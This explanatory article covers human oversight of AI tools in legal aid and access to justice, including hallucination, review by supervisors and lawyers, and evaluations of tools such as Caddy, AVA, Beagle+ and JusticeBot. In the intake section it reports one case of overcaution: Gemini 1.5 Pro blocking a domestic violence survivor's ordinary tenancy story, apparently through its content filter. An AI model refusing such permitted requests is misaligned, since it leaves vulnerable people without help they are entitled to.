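# Human oversight of AI in legal decisions and access to justice

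## Unmet legal need and what human oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in law is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does when it helps decide a legal matter or helps someone choose what to do about one. It matters for access to justice, which is people's ability to use the law to protect their interests whatever their income. Courts, government departments, legal aid offices and people without lawyers now use AI for legal work. Supporters hope it will reach people who currently get no help, while critics worry about what happens to those people when it is wrong. Most proposals for using it safely depend on a person somewhere in the process, but people disagree about where that person should be involved and whether their checking makes much difference.

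### The size of the problem

In the United States, the constitutional right to a lawyer covers defendants in criminal cases but not people in civil cases, such as tenants facing eviction. The Legal Services Corporation reported in *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Congress created the Corporation in 1974, and it is the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, which is free or subsidised legal help for people who cannot pay. The 129 organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, for lack of resources.

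The 92% comes from *The Justice Gap Report* (2022) and is still the Corporation's newest figure. For the report, the Corporation hired NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to survey about 5,000 adults. According to *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), the Corporation's summary of the research, the figure covers only "substantial" problems among the roughly 50 million people with household incomes below 125% of the poverty threshold. These problems typically concern housing, health care, income, education or safety. Of the people who had not sought legal help with one or more problems, 46% gave worry about the cost as a reason.

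When such problems do reach court, one side usually has no lawyer. A person in that position is called a self-represented litigant, or a pro se litigant in the US and a litigant in person in England. The National Center for State Courts, a research body, studied more than 900,000 civil cases in 152 courts from 2012 and 2013. In more than three-quarters of them, at least one party, usually the defendant, had no lawyer, according to *3/4 of civil cases have one unrepresented party* (2015), a notice from NCCRC, which campaigns for a right to counsel in civil cases. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, still apply about that share to the twenty million cases that state courts receive each year. The sample is old, and newer state counts are hard to compare with it. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *FY2026 Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation* (2026), for example,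 covers only 37% of the state's filings and counts a party as represented once a lawyer has appeared, even if the lawyer later withdraws.

The small sums at stake help explain the pattern. The National Center for State Courts (2015) found that three-quarters of the judgments in the national sample were for less than $5,200, and a lawyer's fee can easily be as large as a claim of that size. Many defendants in debt cases never respond. There are also early signs that self-representation is rising as chatbots spread.

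In *The Global Justice Gap*, the World Justice Project estimated in 2019 that 1.4 billion people worldwide had unmet civil or administrative justice needs. The organisation's May 2026 mailing, *Redefining People-Centered Justice*, gives a much larger figure of more than five billion. That figure includes victims of crime and people who lack identity documents, secure housing or formal work, so it measures something wider than a shortage of legal help. The United Nations has an official indicator for access to dispute resolution, but the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* gives no figure for it.

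### Legal decisions in and out of court

Most legal problems never come before a judge. The World Justice Project surveyed more than 100,000 households in 101 countries in 2017 and 2018. Of the people with a legal problem, 29% sought advice of any kind, often from family or friends, and 17% took the matter to an authority or other third party. Most preferred to deal with the other side directly. Fewer than one in three understood that their problem was legal.

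The term "legal decision" has to cover more than rulings. A judge makes a legal decision when entering judgment against a debtor, and an official makes one when refusing an asylum claim. A tenant also makes one when she relies on what an adviser or a chatbot has told her and moves out instead of contesting a notice to leave. Her choice may harm her as much as a ruling would, but no court will review it.

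Lawyers distinguish legal information, which explains the law in general, from legal advice, which tells a particular person what to do. In many places only licensed people may give advice, and public chatbots often carry a notice that they offer only information. The two are hard to separate because, for example, a tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give generally wants to know whether her own landlord has given enough.

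Organisations that help people with unmet legal needs have adopted AI quickly. HiiL (2025), a justice innovation institute in The Hague, surveyed 56 legal aid organisations in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas and found that 86% used at least one AI tool, mainly for office tasks such as translation, drafting and proofreading. The sample was not representative, and organisations interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

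### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text and writes replies to prompts, the questions or instructions that users type. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), explains that an LLM learns during training to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sentence. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, adding each new piece to the text so far. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, and legal products such as Lexis+ AI and CoCounsel connect an LLM to a legal database. A chatbot that looks nothing up answers a question about eviction from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date or come mostly from another country.

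In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a chosen set of documents, such as a charity's housing guidance or a collection of statutes, for passages that seem relevant to the user's question. It gives these passages to the model along with the question, and the model bases its answer on them. The operator can update the documents without retraining the model, and a reviewer can check whether the passages support the answer. Errors still occur, because the search may miss the right passage and the model may misstate the one it receives.

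A hallucination is an output that presents something invented as real, such as a court case that does not exist. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary uses the word more broadly, for any incorrect or misleading result from an AI model. The narrow sense is more useful to anyone checking the output, because a quick search for the citation can expose an invented case, while noticing that the model has misdescribed a real case requires reading the judgment.

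How often LLMs hallucinate depends on the model, the question and the date. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues, whose work Lou and Shin cite, asked LLMs about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The newer models that have replaced both are much better, but prominent law firms were still filing documents containing hallucinations in April 2026. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, Sargeant (2026) regards hallucination as a structural feature of how LLMs work. On that view, RAG and extra training on legal text can reduce hallucination but not eliminate it, so the practical questions are how much error a given legal task can tolerate and who will find it.

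### Three points at which people can check

People can test a system before anyone relies on it. Justice Connect, an Australian organisation, uses a tool called Smart Assist to route requests for free legal help to the right team of lawyers. Mistica and colleagues tested it in 2021 on real requests, and Sargeant reports the results. In nine areas of law, including privacy and native title, the scores were too low for operational use, mostly where the tool had few examples to learn from. The researchers also compared scores across groups using F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The tool scored 0.671 overall but 0.540 on requests from older people, a gap that the overall score alone would not have shown. The gap persisted even in the areas of law that the tool handled best. However, a test before launch applies to only one version of a system, and vendors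 often change the underlying model with little notice.

A person can also approve each output before it takes effect, which is known as having a human in the loop. For example, an adviser might read and correct an AI draft before the client sees it. This is the most direct form of human review, in which a person examines a particular output, and it takes time on every case. According to Sargeant, when Walley and Glasspoole-Bird studied AI drafting of witness statements in 2025, verifying each statement offset the time nominally saved in drafting.

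Approval is also a weak safeguard when the approver knows little law. A self-represented litigant who asks a chatbot a question is usually the only person who will review the answer. Lou and Shin argue that this is the worst position to be in. Lay people leave out facts that matter, bury others in a long story and start from popular misconceptions about the law. Models handle such questions badly. In one set of 2025 tests that Lou and Shin cite, LLMs assumed the missing facts without saying so and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. The litigant is then less able than a lawyer to spot errors in the answer. Lou and Shin's own experiment was small and used law exam questions that they had deliberately degraded, but all three models performed worse on the degraded questions.

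The remaining opportunity for oversight comes afterwards, through audit or appeal. An auditor reads a batch of past outputs to look for patterns of error, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time may miss. In an appeal, the person affected asks for a fresh decision. This can correct an individual wrong, but only if the person knows that something went wrong and has the means to act. AI can make errors harder to notice. Sargeant gives the example of a transcription error that enters the record of a hearing, where everyone in later proceedings may treat it as authoritative. If a bad decision results, it may be hard to trace it to the tool.

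### Reasons for human review, and two objections

There are five reasons for human review. First, a person may catch an error before it does harm. Second, review leaves someone answerable for the result, which is why the guidance that Doughty Street Chambers quotes in *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* makes lawyers responsible for whatever they put before a court. Third, unusual facts may call for discretion, and a system that works from patterns in past cases may handle them badly. Fourth, people want a human to hear them, as British judges told Solovey and colleagues in interviews in 2025. Fifth, the public may not accept a process without human review. Meers and colleagues found in 2026 that people trusted AI note-taking in social care about as much as a human's notes if a person reviewed it, and less if nobody did.

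If models made fewer mistakes, the risk of error would be a weaker reason for human oversight. But people would still want to be heard, and someone would still need to answer for the outcome.

One objection to human review is that reviewers are scarce. AI became attractive because there were too few lawyers and advisers, and those same people would have to check its output. An organisation that already turns away half of its eligible applicants has few hours to spare for checking, so requiring a lawyer to review every answer would leave some people without an answer.

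The other main objection is that reviewers may defer to the machine. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong AI recommendation on a question the person would have got right alone. A reviewer who approves everything adds little beyond delay and a signature that reassures people. Scarce resources probably make deference worse. Bruff and Groves (2026), cited by Sargeant, describe social care managers who raised caseload targets after an AI transcription tool saved staff some time. Those staff then have less time to check the tool's output.

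### What the Nuffield Foundation's review found

Sargeant's scoping review, published in July 2026, maps the existing evidence on administrative, civil and family justice in the United Kingdom instead of combining results into a single estimate. Sargeant searched academic, policy and industry sources and left theoretical writing out of the main count, which came to 48 UK studies that presented evidence, 22 of them from 2025. Sargeant rated nine as strong, 27 as moderate and 12 as limited. To cover gaps, Sargeant added another 109 studies, mostly from other countries' courts and legal data, but chose them for relevance, so they are not a representative sample of research worldwide.

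The review also maps 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system: 27 were live, 12 were in pilots and six were at an exploratory stage. Twenty-nine serve judges, civil servants, advisers and other professionals, and 16 deal directly with the public. Developers or vendors described human review of outputs for 17 tools. Another 10 had no such review, and for 18 it was unclear whether there was any. These figures rely on how developers describe their designs, so reviewers for some of the 17 tools may barely glance at the outputs.

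Only seven of the tools had a public evaluation, and in four cases a government or vendor evaluated its own product or paid for the evaluation. Of the 27 live tools, 22 had no public evaluation. Sargeant acknowledges that some organisations may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot learn from those.

Sargeant found no UK study that measured the effects on a person whose case an AI tool had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluators had mostly asked staff how much time they saved and how satisfied they were with the output. Sargeant also found no UK evaluation of a tool in use that tested whether human oversight was effective, although policy and judicial guidance treat it as the main safeguard. The closest evidence came from interviews in which officials judged their own reliance on the tools, which people tend to judge poorly. These findings cover only the UK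 and exclude most of criminal justice, where AI has been studied for longer. King's College London and its partners could begin to improve the evidence with a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters. The trial is under way, and they expect results in spring 2027.

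## Legal aid lawyers and advisers who check AI drafts

Legal aid lawyers and trained advisers are better able than most people to catch an AI tool's mistakes, because they know the law and have usually spoken to the client, but they have little time to check for them. A field trial in the United States and an assistant built for Citizens Advice in England were both meant to give these lawyers and advisers a first draft faster, while a person still made the final decision.

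### The Berkeley field trial

In spring 2023, the State Bar of California approached the law school at UC Berkeley about using technology to widen access to justice. Colleen Chien, a law professor there, and Miriam Kim, a partner at the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, then surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people free access to paid AI tools for one to two months. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), they call this the first field study they know of on lawyers using generative AI.

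According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, the participants received OpenAI's GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel, and Gavel, which turns legal templates into fillable forms. Chien and Kim also invited them to try the free versions of Gemini, Bing Chat, and Claude.

Everyone in the trial got the tools. Chien and Kim also gave a randomly chosen group "concierge" support. These participants saw examples of how colleagues used the tools, could attend office hours, and could email Kim and a team of students when they got stuck.

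By the end, 90% of participants said they were more productive, though only a quarter of participants rated the gain as medium to high. Three-quarters planned to keep using the tools. Of those with concierge support, 88% reported a positive effect from using AI, compared with 62% of those who had only the tools.

Because the support was randomly assigned, the 26-point difference is decent evidence that help with the tools changed how people felt about them. It is not evidence that the tools themselves raised productivity, since no group worked without them. All of these figures are also self-reported, and participants who had personal help from the researchers may have been inclined to answer favorably. The figures do not measure whether clients got better advice, kept their homes or won their cases.

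The trial also narrowed a gap between men and women. At the start, women were a third as likely as men to be using AI already, and half of them were unsure about it or did not plan to use it, compared with 28% of men. Chien and Kim found no statistically significant difference between men's and women's outcomes by the end. With only 91 participants, they could have missed a modest difference, but the early gap was large. Women make up about three-quarters of the legal aid workforce, so an office that leaves staff to discover AI for themselves may end up with a tool that most of them do not use.

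Chien and Kim released their first draft in March 2024, so the tools date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them.

### Tasks that a lawyer can check quickly

The participants still worried about hallucination when the trial ended, so they chose tasks where a mistake would do little harm or would be easy to spot. They mainly chose summaries, first drafts, preliminary research and translation into plain language. In Legal Talk Network's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024), Chien explained that legal aid lawyers don't have time to double-check everything, so AI saves them work only where precision matters less.

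A lawyer who asks AI for a summary can compare it with the original. Michael Semanchick of the Innocence Center, for example, used CoCounsel to summarise appeal court opinions and trial records. If a statement in the summary looks odd, the lawyer can find the passage it came from. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out a witness reads as smoothly as a complete one, and only someone who knows the record will notice.

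First drafts suit AI because the lawyer already knows the client's story and would have to read and revise the document anyway. Kim gave the example of a letter to a landlord or a government agency. Such a letter needs no legal citations, so the model has no need to generate case names that could turn out to be invented. The lawyer can check the letter's dates, sums and admissions against the client's papers in a few minutes.

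In preliminary research, the lawyer treats the AI's answer as a lead and opens the statute or judgment before relying on it. Some participants also used AI to confirm research they had already done, and they checked again if its answer conflicted with their findings. Both uses are safe only if the lawyer opens the source, and some lawyers have filed AI-generated citations in court without doing so.

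Plain-language versions are also easy to check, because the lawyer understands the original and can see whether the simpler text means the same thing. But when the model translates a letter into a language the lawyer cannot read, a bilingual colleague has to check it.

Even with this caution, Kim said that lawyers in the pilot had caught inaccurate output and that other errors had surely got past them.

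### Caddy and the supervisor's check

Citizens Advice is a network of local charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. It helped 2.8 million people in 2024. Many of its advisers are trainees, who used to message a supervisor when a client's question was too hard. The supervisor looked up the answer and typed a reply. As demand grew, there were too few experienced supervisors, so clients waited while trainees queued for help.

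The Citizens Advice branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, built Caddy to shorten that queue. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government team, helped develop it for wider use. Stuart Pearson of the branch described it in March 2025, and Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains the process.

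Suppose a client phones because a benefit payment has stopped. The adviser types a question into the office chat software. Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's GOV.UK website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and passes what it finds to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which drafts an answer with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can edit it or add context before pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Once the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer with any added context and explains it in ordinary words to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

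Caddy has a human in the loop in the strict sense because a supervisor must approve its answers. This approval also has a regulatory purpose. Organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice in Britain, and in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) Pearson argued that Caddy fits the rules because it does not give advice itself. A supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates each answer first.

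According to Sargeant, the developers tested Caddy in a randomised trial that sent each request either to Caddy or, as before, straight to a supervisor. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the trial covered more than 1,000 calls. *Caddy*, a government summary of the project, reports that 80% of drafts were of "high enough quality" to go to advisers unrevised, usually within about four minutes. Responses previously took ten minutes, according to Stanford Law School.

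The government's summary does not define "high enough quality". A supervisor might approve an answer that is correct but incomplete, or rewrite one that is correct but clumsy. The 80% is an approval rate, though Stanford Law School treats it as an accuracy rate, with Caddy right eight times out of ten. If a busy supervisor approves a wrong answer, that answer counts towards the 80%. To measure accuracy, a second expert would have to check a sample of approved drafts without knowing the supervisor's decision.

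Supervisors held back or changed about one draft in five, so they were not approving everything by habit. Pearson's team traced many of the weak drafts to vague questions from some advisers and to specialised welfare and debt questions that the two websites did not cover. The number of errors the supervisors missed is unknown.

Advisers with Caddy were also more than twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they had resolved the client's problem. The government's summary says they were more likely to resolve it, but that result rests on the advisers' own reports, and nobody appears to have asked the clients. Sargeant could find no full report of the trial, only headline results in a blog post that said the trial "wasn't without issues" and promised a follow-up, which had not appeared by July 2026.

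Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a test in which advisers at the British debt charity checked more than 500 AI-drafted letters confirming what a client had been told. Over 45% went out unchanged, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two or three minutes. These figures depend on the advisers' own judgement of when a letter was ready, but they distinguish drafts that need a quick fix from those that need more extensive editing. A manager can use them to estimate how long review will take.

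By September 2026, Citizens Advice had expanded Caddy to more than 40 local offices, and over 70 were waiting for it, according to *Building better frontline services*, a page on i.AI's projects. Advisers gave it a 90% approval rating, which doesn't measure whether its answers are right.

The checking requirement also seems to have loosened. Originally, a supervisor had to review every response. Some advisers found the wait frustrating, and by March 2025 Pearson's team was exploring letting experienced advisers approve responses themselves and creating a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review. i.AI now describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed", but does not explain on that page who decides. This could be a sensible use of scarce supervisors, but the 80% figure comes from a trial in which supervisors still checked the drafts. A trainee who asks Caddy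 a question because she does not know the answer would also struggle to notice a wrong reply.

Selective review can be more structured. In Columbia University's *AI for Justice*, a legal aid organisation describes a chatbot for its paralegals that sends a conversation to a supervisor when certain terms appear, such as "domestic violence". Supervising lawyers also audit past conversations every week, month and quarter. These audits can catch cases the chatbot misses, since a caller may describe a violent partner without using any of the listed terms.

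### Sorting applicants by eligibility and problem

Before a legal aid office advises anyone, its staff check the applicant's income, location and type of problem against the office's rules to decide whether it can help. This first stage is called intake, and in the US applicants may wait on hold for hours before it begins. The rules are hard to turn into ordinary software because they can change from week to week as grants begin and end, and because they use vague terms, such as a "severe" repair problem.

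Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, describe a tool they piloted for tenants in Missouri with four legal aid programmes. A tenant can use it on a phone in about five minutes. Ordinary code checks the fixed requirements, such as where the tenant lives. The tenant then describes the problem in her own words, and the tool sends her description and the local programme's full intake rules to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. The model can accept the applicant, refuse her, or ask up to ten follow-up questions. The tenant sees a cautious result, such as "you probably qualify", along with the programme's phone number and a warning that the AI can be wrong.

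To test the approach, Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 tenants' stories with help from ChatGPT and decided the right response to each under three programmes' rules. They ran the resulting 48 test cases through eight models. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 score of 0.82, while the others scored between 0.56 and 0.69. The comparison favoured GPT-4-turbo because Steenhuis and Westermann had used it to refine the instructions. Its score varied with the rules, from 0.94 for the eastern Missouri programme to 0.69 for the central Missouri one.

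The type of error matters more than the overall score. Across all 384 results, the models asked 83 unnecessary questions, wrongly accepted 49 applicants and wrongly refused three. Only 23 of the 48 cases should not have been refused, so the eight models had 184 chances to refuse someone wrongly. GPT-4-turbo made one of the three wrong refusals. Six lower-scoring models made none, because they tended to accept people or ask more questions when they should have refused. An office that cares most about not losing a client might reasonably prefer one of those six.

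If the AI wrongly accepts a tenant, an intake worker finds the mistake when they speak by phone. A wrong refusal can do more harm, because the tenant may be days from an eviction hearing and may take the result as final. If she gives up, no one at the office learns that she applied. Steenhuis and Westermann list keeping a human in the loop among their protections against bias, and a refused applicant can call a phone number to ask for a person. But staff see only the applicants who call, so this check misses those who believed the refusal, who need it most.

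AI errors put some people seeking legal help at particular risk. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked a story from a survivor of domestic violence whose landlord would not renew her lease, apparently because of its content filter. Steenhuis and Westermann did not measure whether errors were more common for some groups. In Australia, Smart Assist made more errors for older people. According to Sargeant, it also did somewhat worse for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander users, with an F1 score of 0.638 against 0.671 overall. In criminal law the gap was wider, at 0.571 against 0.650.

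Steenhuis and Westermann also asked a managing attorney at one of the programmes to read 11 simulated conversations with the tool. The attorney agreed with the result in eight and thought the model had missed useful questions in seven, yet gave the tool full marks for overall satisfaction. The model did not, for example, treat a flimsy door or lock as a potentially serious problem. But it twice exposed mistakes in the researchers' own answers by correctly counting the risk of eviction alone as enough to qualify in Kansas City.

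These results come from tests of 2024 models on invented tenants. Steenhuis and Westermann had not yet tested human intake workers on the same cases, so we don't know whether the tool refuses people more or less often than staff do. Some offices are also putting AI on their phone lines. In 2025, Legal Aid of North Carolina was testing a voice agent that takes intake calls at any hour in several languages, according to the legal news site LawSites. In Missouri, people whom the tool wrongly refuses can phone instead, but this helps only if a person eventually answers.

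### Adoption, and whether more people get help

Legal aid staff took up AI quickly in 2025. Everlaw's *Access to Justice AI landscape* reports that 74% of 112 legal aid professionals surveyed that May used AI at work. LawSites, which helped to run the survey, described this as 74% of organisations and contrasted it with 37% of the wider legal profession. That comparison is weak because the respondents were individuals, the 37% covered only generative AI, and Everlaw sells legal software. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation also gave the impression of quick uptake in Legal Talk Network's *Why Is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster Than Other Legal Professionals* (2025), saying that many of the legal aid staff who signed up for the Corporation's AI learning groups in early 2025 already used AI themselves.

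Most of these lawyers and advisers hope AI will let them help more people. In the Everlaw survey, 90% expected to serve more clients if they used AI to its full potential, and 17% expected to serve over 50% more. Thomson Reuters claims in *How AI Is Helping Legal Aid Serve 50% More Clients* that some organisations already serve "as many as" 50% more clients a day, but this is a best-case figure from the company that now sells the AI tool CoCounsel.

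Estimates of the time AI drafting saves depend heavily on how long checking is expected to take. A team at Stanford Law School estimated that it could save a California legal aid group 1.5 to 2.5 hours per client on letters that take two or three hours to write, assuming a lawyer can review each draft in about 15 minutes. If the lawyer has to check every statement against the file, much of that saving disappears, as happened with the AI-drafted witness statements in Britain. The tools also take time to build. Five student teams at Stanford Law School (2026) worked with three legal aid groups from January to June 2026, and none of their tools was ready for wide release that summer.

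Staff may also spend the saved time on the clients they already have. Bréyon Austin, who took part in the Berkeley trial, manages volunteers at a free legal clinic in San Francisco, where each client gets about an hour. Looking up local rules could take 20 minutes of that hour. With AI, the first results came almost at once, and Austin said the lawyers used the time to listen to clients, who left feeling heard. This benefits clients, but the appointments are no shorter, so the clinic does not see more people.

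Broader figures show no clear rise in the number of people helped. AdviceUK, which represents independent advice services, reports in *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) that 51% of the British advice organisations that answered a member survey had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. It adds that smaller organisations often cannot afford AI tools or the training and safeguards to go with them. LexisNexis research reported in Legal Futures' *Pro bono participation stalls as lawyers look to AI* (2026) found that the share of private lawyers doing free work had changed little in two years. Law360's *Pro Bono Leaders See AI's Potential To Close Justice Gap* reports that leaders in the field still expect AI to expand this work, but that its full effect so far is unclear.

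None of this proves that AI has failed to help. Demand may have risen faster than capacity, and many of the offices turning people away may not use AI. A direct test would measure how many clients offices help, and what happens to those clients, before and after the offices adopt a tool, and compare the changes with those at similar offices that have not adopted it yet. The 70 or so Citizens Advice offices waiting for Caddy could provide that comparison if someone starts collecting the data before they get it.

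## Legal information chatbots in Alaska and British Columbia

At Citizens Advice, a trained adviser passes Caddy's answers on to the client. Public chatbots reply directly to the person with the problem, so nobody checks an answer before that person acts on it. The organisations that run these chatbots can test them beforehand and read the conversations afterwards. The Alaska Court System and the People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia that teaches the public about the law, have both described how they did this.

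### AVA and probate in Alaska

In January 2026, Alaska's courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot to guide families through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz, had envisioned a low-cost version of their family law helpline, where staff listen to a caller's situation and offer guidance. The National Center for State Courts gave an initial grant, and Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the company LawDroid, built the software.

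AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The Alaska team turned common questions from official material into question-and-answer pairs, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a webinar summary by the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research group at the Université de Montréal. The model was supposed to answer only from the court's material, but it did not always do so in testing. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. In other tests it inferred incorrect legal rules. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used. The team also removed the chatbot's expressions of sympathy after testers complained that bereaved people had already heard enough condolences.

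To check accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, staff put each question to AVA over several rounds, recorded the reply and graded it for accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then refined the system. Jeannie Sato, who directs the courts' access to justice services, told NBC News that the full set took too long to run and evaluate. The team cut it to 16 questions (15 in the podcast's notes), which included ones AVA had answered wrongly, complicated ones, and basic ones that users would probably ask often.

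A short list like this is useful for catching old faults that return when the model changes, but it is a poor measure of overall accuracy. If a chatbot answers 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. If it answers 91 correctly, the limit falls to about 3%. AVA's 16 questions were not chosen randomly, so the 17% figure is only a rough guide.

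The project was meant to take three months but took well over a year. Marz wanted complete accuracy because someone who acted on a wrong or incomplete answer could harm a family or an estate. By the end, the team had lowered its aims because it was no longer confident that a chatbot could do what the court's human helpers do. Computing cost only about 11 cents for 20 questions under one setup, and most of the burden was staff time. In *Chatbots for justice*, Runyon (2025) advises courts to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time to build the knowledge base and review answers, and 30% of another's for technical work.

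There is little public information about how well AVA has worked since its launch. Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* says each answer links to the court web pages it is based on and tells users to double-check there. The court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit them and publish a report, but it gives no error rate. The links let users check answers, but those who turned to AVA because they found the court's pages confusing may not get much further by rereading them.

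### Beagle+ and its two accuracy figures

Beagle+ covers everyday legal problems in British Columbia, from powers of attorney to used cars. It draws on two websites that People's Law School staff write and volunteer lawyers check, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+*. The software stores passages from these sites in a vector database, which represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, so it can find passages close in meaning to a question even when the wording differs. The model receives these passages, the conversation so far, and instructions to rely on the school's content and to say when there is none. The database updates every night to pick up changes to the web pages.

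The library did not prevent every error. An early version told users that private car sales are always final, a claim the Cyberjustice Laboratory describes as a common misconception about the province's law.

*How to test a GenAI chatbot* (People's Law School, 2025) describes how the school tested Beagle+ on 42 questions from real people before launch. The school chose challenging questions, including 17 that its websites did not answer. The team wrote an ideal response to each, and three lawyers judged whether Beagle+'s reply was "safe", meaning legally accurate on anything that might affect a person's rights or next steps. The number of safe replies rose from 35 in September 2023, with GPT-3.5, to 41 in November, with GPT-4-turbo and revised instructions. The lawyers also graded how useful each reply was, and the number rated "very valuable" rose from one to 25. One version that used GPT-4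 also gave 41 safe replies but only one very valuable one, so an accurate chatbot may still be of little help.

People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports that the Beagle+ chatbot's accuracy was 70% in April 2023, 80% that October, 90% in December and 99% at the public launch in February 2024. After the launch, the school's lawyers read every conversation and judged 99% legally accurate. They had reviewed more than 5,300 conversations by February 2025, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory.

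The 70% on test questions and the 99% on real conversations are not directly comparable. The school left easy questions out of its test because AI almost always gets them right, but the public asks plenty of them. Suppose one conversation in ten is as hard as the test questions and the chatbot handles the rest perfectly. A chatbot that gets 70% of the hard questions right would then score 97% overall without any improvement.

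The reviewers also had less information for judging replies after launch. In the test, they had an ideal answer to compare with each reply. In real conversations, they saw only what the user typed, so a reply could look correct but be wrong for a user who had left out an important fact. The model and its instructions had also changed since the test.

The 99% at launch cannot be a simple score on the 42 questions either, because 41 correct answers would be 97.6% and 42 would be 100%. The timeline also does not fit the published test, in which 98% of replies were safe in November 2023, a month before the school reported 90%. The school does not explain how it calculated the percentages. The rise from 35 to 41 safe replies is better evidence of improvement because the questions stayed the same, but the team was also adjusting Beagle+ in response to those questions.

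If 1% of 5,300 conversations were flawed, that would be about 53. The school says it fixed every problem it flagged, about half by changing the web content and half by changing the chatbot's instructions. For example, Beagle+ now asks which level of court is involved when this is unclear. These fixes help later users, but the person who received a bad answer may have acted on it before a lawyer reads the conversation.

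Reading every conversation became harder as use grew. People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025) reports that lawyers were still reading them all in August 2025, but that the school was testing an AI tool to grade conversations and reduce manual review. By January 2026 there had been over 15,000 conversations, and the equivalent of 0.4 full-time staff reviewed those the AI flagged, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026). That source is an AI-written summary of a conference session, so the details may be unreliable. If the grading model is wrong about the same things as the chatbot, it won't flag those errors. Lawyers could catch some of them by also reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. Beagle+ now runs on ChatGPT-5.4, and the 99% figure is for older models.

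### JusticeBot's fixed paths

The Cyberjustice Laboratory launched JusticeBot with Québec's housing tribunal in July 2021. The tool was built without an LLM. Legal experts consulted the law and past decisions, worked out which questions judges ask and in what order, and arranged them in a flow chart (Westermann and Benyekhlef, *JusticeBot*, 2023). By 2023, JusticeBot had 127 questions and 146 possible conclusions.

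A tenant with bedbugs would first choose "tenant" and then pick her problem from a list. JusticeBot then takes her through points that matter to judges, such as whether the landlord responded quickly and whether she cooperated. Where a legal term is vague, it shows up to five cases in which a judge found that the term applied and up to five in which a judge found that it did not. For example, one judge found that a tenant who paid rent late seven times in 12 months was "frequently" late, while in another case two late payments in three months were not enough. She compares her situation with these cases and chooses an answer. At the end she sees the rights she may have, the outcomes of similar cases, and next steps such as negotiating, seeing a lawyer or filing a claim. She can also go back and change an answer to see what difference it makes.

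Lawyers can check all this text before anyone uses it, so nobody has to review individual conversations for invented law. However, they cannot check the user's own judgement, so if she wrongly decides that her landlord acted quickly enough, JusticeBot will show her the wrong conclusion.

People had used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times by May 2023, but only 35 filled in its survey. Of those, 63% said it gave them the information they needed to understand their situation, 66% said they had a good understanding of possible next steps, and 89% said they would recommend it. The results are encouraging but weak, because the survey came at the end of a path and so probably missed most people whose problem JusticeBot did not cover.

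Over 60 days, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords using JusticeBot chose "Other" instead of a listed problem. Westermann and Benyekhlef point out that these users lost little, since they spent an average of only about 30 seconds on the site, and that thousands of them described their problem, which helps the team choose new topics. They also knew that they had no answer, whereas an LLM may confidently give them a wrong one. But each new topic requires more work from legal experts, so coverage grows slowly. A newer version, JusticeBot+, accepts dictation and photographs and can match ordinary words to legal concepts, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *JusticeBot*. This should help people who could not find the right path, but not those whose problem isn't covered.

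### Forms, and why narrow tasks suit AI

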